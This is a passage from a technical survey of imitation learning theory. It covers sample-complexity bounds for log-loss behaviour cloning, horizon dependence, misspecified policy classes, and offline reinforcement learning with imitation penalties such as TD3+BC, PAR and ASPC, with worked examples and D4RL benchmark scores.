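| N recordings and the transition rule | the smaller of H√(S/N) and SH^(3/2)/N | SH/N | 0.5 and 0.05 |

The table assumes deterministic experts and omits constant factors, so its values are useful only for comparison. MIMIC-MD, the algorithm in the last row, does better than cloning because it knows how the environment responds and can work out where its actions will lead. It splits the expert recordings into two halves and copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. In the other states, it chooses actions so that its visits, in episodes that reach a state missing from the first half, match those in the second half as closely as possible. Knowing how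 the environment responds improves the bound by at least a factor of √H here, whereas querying the expert doesn't improve it in the worst case.

When the expert varies its actions, bounding the lost reward through an error rate gives a looser bound than necessary. Even with a single state, the total variation distance between the expert's action probabilities and their observed frequencies shrinks only like √(|A|/N). Rajaraman and colleagues avoid the error rate by analysing a learner that plays each action as often as the expert did in the recordings. They pair the learner's episodes with the expert's so that, on average, the learner loses reward only after reaching a state missing from the recordings. This gives a bound of SH²·log(N)/N, which is nearly the same as for a deterministic expert and does not depend on the number of actions.

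One of the two factors of H in these bounds comes from allowing the expert's policy to change at every step. Such a policy consists of S × H separate choices, one for each state at each step, and the learner has to learn each one from the demonstrations. An expert that uses the same policy at every step makes only S choices, which is one reason an offline learner can sometimes avoid the quadratic dependence on H.

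## How the logarithmic loss removes a factor of the horizon

Bounds that count states are little use to a policy that reads camera images, because almost every image is new. Foster and colleagues count candidate policies instead. Let Π be a finite set of policies that contains the expert, and let the total reward of an episode lie between 0 and R. For a deterministic expert and N recorded episodes, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

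J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / N.

Under the same assumptions, the usual argument based on the error rate gives a bound of order RH · log(|Π|/δ)/N, so the new bound removes a factor of H. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = H, and the new bound grows linearly with the horizon instead of quadratically. The learner needs no simulator and no further queries to the expert, and the result holds even when a single mistake is irreversible. A method that also uses rewards has to improve on this bound to justify its added complexity.

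Suppose there are a million candidate policies, δ is 0.05, N is 1,000, and R and H are both 100. The logarithm is 17.5, so the gap is at most about 14. The older bound is 168, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 100. If H and R both double, the new bound doubles to 28 out of a possible 200, while the older one quadruples to 672.

*Log-loss behaviour cloning* chooses the policy in Π with the highest sum of log π(a|s) over all recorded state-action pairs. The loss on each step is −log π(a|s), which is 0.11 when the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 when it gives that action a probability of 0.01. Practitioners already use this loss widely, including to train language models to predict the next token.

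### Measuring error over whole episodes

The proof treats each recorded episode as one observation. A trajectory τ is the full sequence of states and actions, and a policy and its environment together give every trajectory a probability. The squared Hellinger distance between the learner's trajectories and the expert's is

D² = Σ ( √P̂(τ) − √P_E(τ) )², summed over all trajectories τ.

D² runs from 0, when the two distributions coincide, to 2, when they have no trajectory in common. The toy expert always follows the same trajectory, holding in the lane three times. The toy learner produces it with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so D² = (√0.729 − 1)² + 0.271 ≈ 0.29.

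The learner does not know the transition probabilities, but they are the same for every policy. The policy that minimises the log loss is therefore also the one that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. For this policy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / N.

To see why, take any candidate π and compute √(P_π(τ)/P_E(τ)) for each recorded episode. Its expected value over the expert's episodes is 1 − D²/2, where D is the distance between π and the expert. Because the episodes are independent, the product over all N of them has expected value (1 − D²/2)^N, which is at most e^(−ND²/2). Cloning can select π over the expert only if this product is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches 1 with probability no greater than its expected value, so the probability here is at most e^(−ND²/2). Over all candidates whose D² exceeds the bound, these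 probabilities sum to at most δ. H does not appear in this argument because the independent observations are the N episodes, not the NH steps.

The remaining problem is to bound the lost reward in terms of D² without loosening the bound to account for the new states that the learner reaches. Foster and colleagues do this with a quantity ρ(π‖π′) that measures how often two policies disagree at least once in an episode. If we run policy π for an episode and, in each state, also draw the action that π′ would have taken, ρ(π‖π′) is the probability that the two actions ever differ.

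When the toy expert drives, the learner disagrees with probability 0.1 at each of three steps, so the chance of at least one disagreement is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. When the learner drives, it also disagrees with the expert whenever it is on the verge, which raises the expected number of disagreements from 0.30 to 0.56. The chance of at least one disagreement is still 0.271, because the learner can reach the verge only by disagreeing first.

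This symmetry is general. The probability that two policies agree throughout is a sum, over all trajectories, of

P(s₁) × the product over t of π(a_t|s_t) · π′(a_t|s_t) · P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).

Exchanging π and π′ leaves the sum unchanged, because it makes no difference which policy chooses the actions while the two agree. The average error rate does not have this symmetry. For the sum, a probability under the learner's states equals a probability under the expert's, so the argument avoids the change of state distribution and introduces no factor of H.

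Two inequalities finish the proof. A deterministic expert gives zero probability to any trajectory containing an action it would not take, so each such trajectory adds P̂(τ) to D². Together these terms make up ρ(π̂‖π_E), which is therefore at most D². Meanwhile, by Syed and Schapire's argument, only episodes with a disagreement can lose reward, so the gap is at most R · ρ(π_E‖π̂). By symmetry,

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ R · ρ ≤ R · D² ≤ 2R · log(|Π|/δ) / N.

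The 8 appears because the published proof allows an extra factor of 4 between ρ and D². With the tighter constant, the bound in the example is 3.4 instead of 14.

The older argument gives a bound that is too large by a factor of H because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. The recordings limit ρ to the order of log(|Π|/δ)/N. The error rate per step then lies between ρ/H, if each faulty episode contains one mistake, and ρ, if mistakes fill the whole episode. The older argument takes the higher rate, ρ, and multiplies it by H² to get H²ρ, but that multiplier is appropriate only when the rate is ρ/H. In both cases the loss is at most Hρ.

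The logarithm is only partly responsible for this. If every candidate is deterministic, a learner can pick one that makes no errors on the recordings. A policy whose ρ exceeds r will fit all N episodes with probability at most (1−r)^N, and the same sum over candidates gives a gap of at most R · log(|Π|/δ)/N, or 1.7 in the example. Foster and colleagues make this point, up to constants. The log loss becomes important when the candidates are stochastic or the fit is imperfect. Stopping with an excess log loss of κ adds only about Rκ to the bound, whereas an excess error rate of κ can add RHκ. This comparison somewhat overstates the log loss's advantage, since the first κ is a total over the episode and the second is an average per step.

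### Sharing parameters across time steps

The bound can still depend on the horizon through log|Π|. With S states and two actions, log|Π| is S·log 2 for deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step, and H times as large if the rule can change between steps. The table shows the published bound for S = 50, H = 100, δ = 0.05 and N = 100,000.

| Reward | Same rule at every step | Separate rule for each step |
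|---|---|---|
| At most 1 per episode | 0.003 | 0.28 |
| At most 1 per step | 0.31 | 27.8 |

The bottom right-hand cell is the tabular setting in which Rajaraman and colleagues proved that quadratic dependence on the horizon is unavoidable, so the two results agree. The left-hand column is closer to practice, because a neural network usually applies the same weights at every step. This is true even of a transformer, whose output depends on everything that came before. For a softmax policy with d shared linear parameters, D² is of order d/N, and H appears only inside a logarithm.

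DAgger's theoretical advantage also depends on this distinction. With separate rules, a log-loss version of DAgger replaces R in the bound with the recoverability constant u, which can make the bound much smaller. With shared parameters, its bound is of order uH · log|Π|/N. For rewards of up to 1 per step, this is better than the bound for plain cloning only if u is well below 1.

### Experts who vary their actions

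An expert who chooses at random would disagree with itself. Two independent draws from the same policy are likely to differ somewhere in a long episode, so ρ can be close to 1 even for a perfect copy. For these experts, Foster and colleagues go back to the performance difference lemma. Let σ² be the expected sum of A^E(s,a)² over an expert episode, which measures how much reward depends on the expert's random choices. Up to constant factors, they prove that

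J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ √( σ² · log(|Π|/δ) / N ) + R · log N · log(|Π|/δ) / N.

For a deterministic expert σ² is zero, and only the faster second term remains.

The gap is the average, over the learner's episodes, of the summed losses −A^E. Over the expert's episodes, the same sum has mean zero and variance σ². Moving from one trajectory distribution to another at Hellinger distance D can shift such an average by about σD, and D is of order √(log(|Π|/δ)/N), which is where the square root comes from. The sum might vary much more on the learner's episodes than on the expert's, so the proof stops the running total once it exceeds R times a logarithmic factor, which almost never happens on the expert's episodes.

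The variance σ² is at most R². At that maximum, the first term in the earlier example is about 13, and halving it takes four times as many recordings. If no single action changes the expected total reward by more than 1, σ² is at most H and the first term falls to at most 1.3. At N = 1,000, the second term, about 12 before constants, is then the larger of the two. For large N, the number of recordings needed for a given gap grows like H² when the variance is at its maximum and like H when each action's effect is limited in this way.

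This is compatible with the tabular bound of order SH²·log(N)/N, which also covers experts who vary their actions, because that bound concerns the gap averaged over all the datasets the learner might have received. A learner that copies observed frequencies will take the better action too rarely after some datasets and too often after others, and these errors largely cancel in the average. They do not cancel when the learner has only one dataset, and Foster and colleagues prove that the 1/N rate can then fail with constant probability.

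### Lower bounds that survive questions to the expert

Without further assumptions, no algorithm can improve on the order H/N for deterministic experts, even with only two candidate policies. In a slightly simplified version of the proof, each episode starts in a rare state with probability 1/N and otherwise in a common state, and stays there. The two candidates differ only in the rare state, where the expert's action earns 1 per step, and no action earns any reward in the common state. With probability about 0.37, all N recordings miss the rare state and the learner must guess between the candidates, so its overall expected loss is about 0.18H/N.

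An expert who answers questions throughout N training episodes does not help, because the learner reaches the rare state no more often than it appears in the recordings. Recoverability does not help either, since u is 1 here.

For experts who vary their actions, the construction has a fork every K steps. The branch taken determines the reward for the next K steps, and the learner does not know which branch is rewarded. One candidate expert goes left slightly more than half the time and the other slightly less. N recordings contain NH/K choices at forks, so the learner can estimate the expert's preference only to within about √(K/(NH)). Over a whole episode, that error can reduce the expected reward by about √(HK/N). The variance σ² is at most HK, so the first term of the upper bound has the right order. With a single fork at the start, the loss is of order H/√N, again even if the learner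 can ask the expert questions.

Recorded rewards would help in the fork example but not in the rare-state example. At the forks, a single recorded reward would reveal which branch is rewarded, and a learner that always took that branch would beat the expert. In the rare-state example, the data lacks rewards in the same states where it lacks the expert's actions.

These are worst cases, and online learning can be far better on particular tasks. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a complicated random rule, but a simple second action can correct any mistake. DAgger learns the correction in a few episodes. An offline learner that must choose a policy from Π has to learn the complicated rule, which requires a number of recordings that grows with log|Π|.

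In a variant of this task, AggreVaTe needs only a few episodes if the learner receives the expert's advantage for every action in each state it visits. Attaching the same advantages to the expert's recordings does not reduce the number of recordings an offline learner needs. So even a critic that is perfect on the recorded states is not guaranteed to improve on cloning.

### Varying the horizon in experiments

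Foster and colleagues used four tasks to test the predicted dependence on the horizon H. For each horizon, they recorded a neural-network expert and trained a fresh network of the same architecture to copy it. They scaled rewards so that the expert's total reward per episode averaged at most 1. Under this scaling, the theory predicts no explicit dependence on H.

| Task | Horizons compared | Effect of a longer horizon on the gap |
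|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, a simulated walking figure | 50 to 500 | Little or none |
| BeamRider, an Atari game | 50 to 300 | Little, with some improvement |
| Car, steering between obstacles on a grid | 10 to 40 | Slight increase |
| Dyck, closing brackets in the right order | 10 to 40 | Clear increase |

Walker2d comes from the MuJoCo physics simulator. Its expert was a small network trained for 500,000 steps, and the imitator learned from up to 500 episodes. Foster and colleagues suggest that performance on BeamRider improved because longer episodes contain more state-action pairs. The theorem measures the amount of data in episodes, so it does not account for these extra pairs.

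In Dyck, the language task, a small six-layer GPT-2 model learned from up to 10,000 sequences and earned 1 for a correctly closed string and 0 otherwise. Foster and colleagues attribute the growing gap to the task itself, since closing longer strings takes a more complex policy and therefore a larger Π. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the norms of the expert network's weight matrices. The logarithm of this product rose much more with H for Dyck than for Car. The explanation fits the theory, but the measure is indirect, and such an experiment can hardly refute a theory that allows log|Π| to grow with the task.

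The design also favours the theorem, because an imitator with the expert's architecture should be able to represent the expert. Walker2d's actions are real-valued, so ρ is essentially 1 and the bound is vacuous. Cloning still worked there, but it can do much worse on other continuous tasks.

Changing the loss made less difference than one might expect from the theory. On Walker2d and Car, training on squared error gave a similar gap to training on the log loss. But in a Walker2d run with 500 episodes of 500 steps, policies with nearly the same squared error on held-out data earned quite different rewards. An estimate of the trajectory Hellinger distance tracked reward better than squared error did.

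### When no candidate matches the expert

All these guarantees assume realisability. The maximum-likelihood argument relies on it to show that the chosen policy fits the recordings at least as well as the expert does. If the learner's network is too small, or the learner lacks a sensor that the expert had, the problem is *misspecified* and the argument fails.

How badly it fails depends on how one measures the mismatch. If the best candidate disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of recorded steps, cloning that minimises the error rate can lose an amount of order RHε, which brings back the factor of H. Foster and colleagues also give a bound without that factor, but it requires the best candidate to be close to the expert in χ² divergence over whole trajectories. This condition is demanding because the divergence is infinite if the candidate gives zero probability to anything the expert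 sometimes does.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies the intermediate case, in which some candidate is close to the expert in Hellinger distance. Let C be the factor by which the chosen policy's squared distance from the expert can exceed the best candidate's, given unlimited data. For the log loss, C can be of order H · log W, where W is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the expert and a candidate give to the same action. If a candidate gives zero probability to an action the expert takes, W is infinite and there may be no finite C.

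For example, let the expert be deterministic and let Π contain two policies. Policy A copies the expert perfectly except in one episode in 1,000, where it gives the expert's action a probability of 0.01 at every step. Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 0.996 at every step of every episode. Over 100 steps, the average log loss per episode is 0.46 for A and 0.40 for B, so more data makes the learner more likely to choose B. But B departs from the expert in 33% of episodes, compared with 0.1% for A. At a horizon of 10, the log loss still selects B, but B departs from the expert in only 4% of episodes. The log loss penalises A at every step of a bad episode, although a single departure is enough to ruin the episode.

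Rohatgi and colleagues show that the recordings contain enough information to avoid this. They adapt the ρ-estimator, a method from statistics whose ρ is unrelated to the probability of disagreement. It compares candidate policies by the ratio of their probabilities for a whole trajectory and converts that ratio to a score between −1 and 1, which limits the influence of any single episode. C is then a constant that does not depend on the horizon. But the method is impractical for large networks, because it must find the policy that does best against the strongest alternative, using an objective that contains a product of H ratios.

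Two fixes that need less computation also help less. The first is to run log-loss cloning on separate parts of the data and use the ρ-estimator only to choose among the few resulting policies, which makes a bad outcome less likely. The second applies when a small model is learning from a large one whose probabilities are available. Mixing some of the large model's probability into the loss removes the dependence on W, apart from logarithmic factors. C still grows with H with either fix.

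Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable for a broad class of methods that fit one time step after another, even if the method knows the expert's policy exactly. The result also covers some interactive methods, including forward training. But the best candidate in their construction has a squared distance of only 2^(−H) from the expert, so the error is still negligible after multiplying that distance by H. The theorem limits what anyone can prove about C, but it does not show that these methods lose much reward.

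Computation limits how far abandoning step-by-step losses can reduce C. Assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard, no efficient algorithm for a simple class of sequence models with fixed features can make C grow more slowly than every power of H. With only two possible tokens, learning blocks of K tokens together reduces C to the order of H/K, but the computation required rises steeply with K.

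The reward gap grows with √C rather than C, because it depends on the distance rather than the squared distance. With unlimited data, the gap is at most of order R · √C · D, where D is now the best candidate's distance from the expert. If C equals H and D is 0.01, the bound is 0.1R at a horizon of 100 and R, which is vacuous, at 10,000.

### Experts who see or can do more than the learner

In robotics, misspecification often arises when engineers train an expert in a simulator with access to the exact state, then train a second policy to copy it from camera images alone. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) relates the resulting loss of reward to how well the images reveal the state. The decodability error at a step is the probability that the best possible guess at the true state, given everything seen so far, is wrong. If total reward is scaled to at most 1, some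 policy that uses only the images loses at most twice the sum of these errors relative to the expert. An error of 0.1% at each of 100 steps therefore allows a loss of up to 20% of the maximum reward. This upper bound accumulates over the episode, but it doesn't show that the actual loss does too.

Song and colleagues compared imitation with reward-based learning on three simulated locomotion tasks, with a walker, a dog and a humanoid. The imitating policies normally saw the last three observations and learned by DAgger or cloning. The reward-based policy saw the same observations but had no expert. Imitation became less competitive as the experimenters added motor noise. Training the expert with extra motor noise made its actions easier to predict and could improve the imitating policy, even when the target task lacked that noise. So the best expert to imitate is not always the one trained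 for the target task. These experiments support the view that misspecification limits imitation, but they do not isolate its effect on the horizon.

The expert may also have a different body from the learner. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* studies a learner that can interact with the environment but sees no rewards. If the transition probabilities are known, a tournament between all pairs of policies achieves a gap linear in the effective horizon, but it is as impractical as the ρ-estimator. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee good performance with a number of interactions polynomial in H, even if it can query the expert's Q function.

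The paper proposes an extra assumption, *reward-agnostic policy completeness*. For each policy in Π and each reward function under consideration, free choice of actions in the expert's states would allow some largest average improvement on that policy, and the policies in Π may fall short of it. The completeness error ε_Π is the greatest such shortfall. It can be small even if Π does not contain the expert, provided that the learner has another way to do nearly as well.

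The paper's algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between finding a reward function on which the expert beats the learner and improving the policy on that function. It starts its practice runs from recorded states instead of always starting at the beginning. With unlimited expert data,

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ Hε_Π + H²ε_opt + H√(log|𝓡|/k),

where ε_opt is the error in optimising the policy, 𝓡 is the set of reward functions and k is the number of rounds. More computation can shrink the last two terms, which leaves Hε_Π. The paper counts any constant ε_Π as a success because the bound is then linear in H. But the bound is vacuous once ε_Π reaches 1. At H = 100, an ε_Π of 0.05 would leave a useful bound of 5. The condition also does not capture whether any policy can recover from a mistake, as the paper acknowledges with the example of a cliff.

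In one experiment, a simulated four-legged ant had to cross a maze in which a barrier blocked the expert's route. Across ten random seeds, GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the maze. In other experiments, the learner's limbs differed from the expert's in length and joint range. GUITAR learned faster than standard inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, while cloning did consistently poorly. GUITAR had a considerable advantage in these main experiments because its practice runs started from states visited by the best policy the learner could execute.

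The theory behind those starting states applies a coverage coefficient to the best policy in Π rather than the expert. Demonstrations from an expert with a different body may cover that policy's states poorly, however good the expert is. A large set of mediocre recordings from a robot like the learner can then provide better starting states.

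## Adding an imitation penalty to a learned value function

A cloned policy makes no use of rewards, even when the recordings include them. The simplest remedy is to train a critic on the rewards and let the policy seek high estimated value, while charging it for every departure from the recorded actions. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this by changing a single line of an existing algorithm. Their method, TD3+BC, looks for the policy π that maximises

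λQ̂(s,π(s)) − ‖π(s) − a‖²,

averaged over the recorded pairs of state s and action a. The policy is deterministic, and an action is a list of real numbers, such as a steering angle and a throttle setting. The squared distance is the imitation penalty. With λ = 0 the method is behaviour cloning with a squared-error loss, and a very large λ leaves almost pure reward maximisation. Unlike total variation distance, squared distance treats a steering error of 0.01 as small.

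### Why the critic errs on actions nobody recorded

The underlying algorithm, TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), normally learns by trial and error. For each recorded step it moves the estimate Q̂(s,a) towards the target

r + γQ̂(s′,π(s′)),

where r is the recorded reward and s′ the recorded next state. But π(s′) is the current policy's choice, and the recordings may not contain it. For such an action Q̂ is only the network's extrapolation from other inputs. Since the policy favours actions that the critic overrates, the target passes overestimates back to earlier states. An online learner would try the action, earn less than predicted and correct the critic, but an offline learner never gets that correction. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target, which helps a little. Fujimoto and Gu still found that without the imitation penalty it scored well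 only on some datasets recorded by random policies.

Recordings of one consistent expert contain only one action per state, so they can determine the value of Q̂ at that action but not its slope. The policy follows the slope. Suppose the expert steers at 0.50 and Q̂ happens to rise there by 1 per unit of steering. With λ = 0.1, the policy settles at 0.55, whether or not the change is an improvement.

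The right λ depends on the units of reward. If actions lie between −1 and 1, the squared distance is at most 4 per action dimension, whereas Q̂ grows with the size of the rewards. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set

λ = α / (average of |Q̂(s,a)| over the data),

with α = 2.5. An average |Q̂| of 25 gives λ = 0.1. Doubling every reward doubles Q̂ and halves λ, which leaves the trade-off where it was. In practice they compute the average over each training batch, and they also rescale every feature of the state to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

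### A bound on the gap

Fujimoto and Gu justify the method by experiment, but an elementary argument does bound its gap to the expert. It makes three assumptions:

- The data are unlimited and come from the expert alone, with states weighted as in the discounted distribution d_E.
- The expert is deterministic and belongs to the policy class.
- The learner π̂ attains the exact maximum of the objective for the final critic.

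Let x(s) be the distance ‖π̂(s) − π_E(s)‖, and let e(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − Q^π̂(s,a) be the critic's error relative to the learner's true Q function. Let L be the smallest constant such that moving an action by a distance x changes e by at most Lx. All averages below are over d_E.

1. The expert pays no imitation penalty, so its score is λ𝔼[Q̂(s,π_E(s))]. The learner's score is at least as high: λ𝔼[Q̂(s,π̂(s))] − 𝔼[x²] ≥ λ𝔼[Q̂(s,π_E(s))]. Rearranging, 𝔼[Q̂(s,π_E(s)) − Q̂(s,π̂(s))] ≤ −𝔼[x²]/λ.
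2. By the expert's-states form of the performance difference lemma, the gap is 1/(1−γ) times 𝔼[Q^π̂(s,π_E(s)) − Q^π̂(s,π̂(s))].
3. Since Q^π̂ = Q̂ − e, the quantity inside that average is Q̂(s,π_E(s)) − Q̂(s,π̂(s)) plus e(s,π̂(s)) − e(s,π_E(s)). The first difference averages to at most −𝔼[x²]/λ, and the second is at most Lx. The gap is therefore at most 𝔼[Lx − x²/λ]/(1−γ).
4. The expression Lx − x²/λ is largest at x = λL/2, where it equals λL²/4.

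Hence

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ λL²/(4(1−γ)).

With λ = 0.1, L = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2.5. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that is 2.5 out of a possible 100.

A critic that overestimates every value by 50 does no harm, because its error has no slope, but a critic with the wrong slope does. Suppose a task has one state, the expert's action is 0, and the true reward falls by 0.5 for each unit of action above 0. If the critic's estimate rises by 0.5 per unit, L is 1. The learner settles on an action of 0.025 and loses 0.0125 in reward at every step, or 1.25 in total, which is half the bound.

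Step 3 also gives a condition under which the learner beats the expert. Let x̄ be the root-mean-square distance between their actions, which can be computed from the recordings. The gap is at most (Lx̄ − x̄²/λ)/(1−γ), which is negative once x̄ exceeds λL, so checking the condition requires knowing L. With the same numbers, the gap is at most 2.5 at a distance of 0.05 and at most zero at 0.1, and at 0.12 the learner must be better by at least 2.4. A large departure implies improvement because the learner makes one only if the estimated gain is larger than the critic's error could account for.

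In practice the maximisation is never exact. If the learner's score falls short of the maximum by κ, the bound increases by κ/(λ(1−γ)), by the same argument. In the example, a shortfall of 0.001 increases the bound by 1.

### Where the distribution shift went

The bound is weaker than it looks. It is linear in the effective horizon and does not depend explicitly on the states the learner visits, but L measures the critic's error against Q^π̂, so L includes all the compounding error that follows once the learner leaves the recorded states.

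Suppose a change of 1 in steering takes the car off the road permanently, so Q^π̂ falls by 100, but the critic's estimate does not change. Then L is at least 100. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 as before, the bound is at least 25,000, although the largest possible gap is 100. Bringing the bound back to 2.5 would require a λ of at most 0.00001, which would make the method almost identical to cloning. More generally, if L equals the effective horizon, the bound becomes λ/(4(1−γ)³).

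L can be small if the learner itself recovers from small errors and the critic's slope is about right. This is a stronger condition than the recoverability used in the analysis of DAgger, where the expert takes over after the mistake. It is also hard to check, because comparing Q̂ with the returns in held-out expert recordings tests its value at the recorded actions but not its slope. Those returns also come from the expert's policy, not the learner's.

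The bound goes to 0 as λ goes to 0. With unlimited expert data, cloning is already perfect, so under this guarantee a value term can only add risk. The reason to include one must be that the data is limited or that the demonstrations can be improved on.

### When the demonstrations are not the expert's

Let ā(s) be the average recorded action in state s. A squared penalty depends on the recorded actions only through this average, apart from a constant that the policy cannot change. Suppose ā(s) lies at a distance b from the expert's action in every state. The expert's own score now includes a penalty of b², and the four steps above give

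J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ (λL²/4 + Lb + b²/λ)/(1−γ).

The three terms pull in different directions. With b = 0.05, L = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 10 at λ = 0.1 but about 30 at both λ = 0.01 and λ = 1. Its minimum is at λ = 2b/L, so worse demonstrations call for more weight on the critic and a worse critic calls for less. (The blow-up at very small λ is partly an artefact of comparing scores. A policy that copies ā exactly is only a distance b from the expert.)

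This still assumes that states appear in the data as often as the expert visits them. If most of the recorded states come from other drivers, the learner might get its higher average score from those states and do worse than the expert in the states the expert visits. This problem goes away if the policy class is flexible enough to choose the action in each state separately, because the learner then scores higher than the expert in every recorded state. A neural network shares weights across states, so it meets this condition only roughly.

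### Scores on expert and mixed data

Most experiments with these methods use D4RL, a collection of benchmark datasets. Its best-known tasks involve three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a well-trained one gets 100. "Expert" data come from a well-trained policy, and "medium" data come from one about a third as good. "Medium-replay" data are all the data collected while training the medium policy, and "medium-expert" data combine the medium and expert sets.

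Across 15 of these datasets, Fujimoto and Gu report a total score of 979 for TD3+BC and 595 for cloning. Fisher-BRC, which also trains a generative model of the data, scored 975 and took more than three times as long to train. The total is a weak measure of the gap to an expert because most of the datasets have no consistently expert demonstrator. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, provide a second comparison on the three expert datasets, using their own cloning runs and published TD3+BC scores.

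| Expert data only | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, Fujimoto and Gu | 105.2 | 111.5 | 56.0 |
| TD3+BC, Fujimoto and Gu | 105.7 | 112.2 | 105.7 |
| Cloning, Kim and Oh | 91.8 | 107.7 | 106.7 |
| TD3+BC, Kim and Oh | 96.7 | 107.8 | 110.2 |

Five of the six differences are below 5 points. The exception is Walker2d in Fujimoto and Gu's runs, where cloning scores varied by about 25 points between random seeds. Kim and Oh's cloned policy did not have this problem. So the critic adds little on expert data, roughly as expected from the derivation, but a lot on mixed data. On Walker2d medium-expert, Fujimoto and Gu report scores of 12.0 for cloning and 101.1 for TD3+BC.

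Fujimoto and Gu also found that a policy trained online with TD3 scored about the same in every episode, while policies trained offline scored far below their averages in some episodes, and their scores jumped between evaluations late in training. TD3+BC's scores vary in this way too, although its policy is deterministic. Fujimoto and Gu hypothesise that a policy which never runs during training generalises poorly to states missing from the data. They did not test this directly, but a large L would produce this failure.

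### The bias of the penalty

The penalty has the opposite cost when the recorded action is poor and the critic is right. Take a single decision with value −a², so that the best action is 0, and let the recorded action be 2. The learner maximises −λa² − (a − 2)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

a = 2/(1+λ).

At λ = 1 the learner chooses action 1, halfway between the action in the data and the best action. It always does better than the demonstrator, as the bound requires when L is 0, but it doesn't reach the best action at any finite λ.

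In the reverse case, the demonstrator's action is the best one, 0, but the critic's estimate is −(a − 1)², which is highest at a = 1. The learner then settles at λ/(1+λ). The table gives the value lost relative to the best action in each case.

| λ | Poor data, correct critic | Perfect data, wrong critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.31 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

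No single λ is good in both columns, and an offline learner may be unable to tell which column it is in.

*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the result in the first column as a theorem. If the recorded action is not optimal and λ is finite, training converges to a policy that is strictly worse than optimal. At the optimal policy, the value function is at its peak, so its gradient is zero, but the imitation penalty still pushes the policy towards the recorded action. Training therefore moves away from the optimal policy.

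This argument depends on two conditions. First, the value function must peak where its slope is zero, but the best action may instead lie at a limit, such as full throttle. If actions are capped at 1, the recorded action is 0.5 and the value rises by 2 per unit of action, λ = 0.5 is enough to reach the optimum. Second, the theorem assumes one recorded action per state. If straight ahead is best but half the drivers steer slightly left and half slightly right, their average is straight ahead and the squared penalty causes no bias.

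In the accompanying toy experiment, actions are two-dimensional, the value of an action a is −‖a‖², and the 10,000 recorded actions are scattered around [2,2]. TD3+BC stopped between the data and the optimum, as did variants that replaced the squared distance with a KL penalty or a weighted likelihood. The weighted likelihood came closest to the optimum, perhaps because it gives better recorded actions more weight.

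The proposed remedy, PAR, changes the action that the policy imitates. For each recorded state, it finds the direction in which Q̂ rises fastest from the policy's current action. It then picks as the target either the recorded action or the action of a slowly updated copy of the policy, whichever lies closer to that direction. If the target is the copy's action, PAR gives the penalty less weight when that action's estimated value is unusual for the state. PAR starts halfway through training.

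Across nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, PAR raised the average score of TD3+BC from 75.3 to 87.7. The largest gains were on Hopper, from 59.3 to 101.8 with medium data and from 60.9 to 101.4 with medium-replay data. Discarding recorded actions that pointed against the critic, without replacing them, raised the average to only 78.7. Without the reduced weight for unusual values, the average was 74.3, slightly below plain TD3+BC, because scores fell on the medium-expert data. So the new targets help only when something else limits how far they stray. The experimenters set that limit by hand for each kind of dataset, which requires some knowledge of the data's quality.

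None of the nine datasets was purely expert. With expert data, PAR would lose a property that the derivation relies on, which is that the expert's score carries no penalty. This holds only if the recorded action remains the target. Once the target is the learner's own earlier action, the distance b is no longer zero and the extra terms return.

### Changing the weight during training

Beeson and Montana (2022), in *Improving TD3-BC*, train TD3+BC for a million steps, then freeze the critic, divide the weight on the imitation penalty by 5 and train the policy for another 250,000 steps. The score on Hopper medium data rose from 56.6 to 100.1, but the scores on the three expert datasets rose by less than 3 points each.

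Freezing the critic stops new overestimates from spreading through the targets, but does not correct slopes that are already wrong. Dividing the imitation weight by 5 is the same as multiplying λ by 5, so for a given L the bound is five times as large. Beeson and Montana's results were sensitive to this factor, particularly on medium-expert data, and they left the weight unchanged for three of the twelve datasets.

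Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm adjust α itself. Their method, ASPC, makes a policy update with the current α, scores the updated policy and works out how a slightly different α would have changed the score. The score combines the usual TD3+BC objective with penalties for abrupt changes in the average Q̂ and in the imitation error. They also prove a bound on the shortfall from the optimal policy π* after T updates:

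J(π*) − J(π_T) ≤ C·L_P·R_max·(ε_β + √ε₀)/(1−γ) − T·δ_min.

L_P is the rate at which the transition probabilities change with the action, R_max is the largest reward, and C is an unspecified constant. ε_β is the largest distance in any state between the actions of π* and those of the policy that generated the data. ε₀ is the average squared imitation error after an initial period of training, and δ_min is the smallest improvement from any later update.

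The proof of the √ε₀ term has a gap. Tan and colleagues bound the difference between two policies' state distributions by the largest distance between their actions in any state. They then split that distance into two parts, one from π* to the data policy and one from the data policy to the learner after initial training. Both parts should be maxima over all states, but for the second they use the average over the data, which is at most √ε₀. An average can be far below the maximum, so the inequality does not follow.

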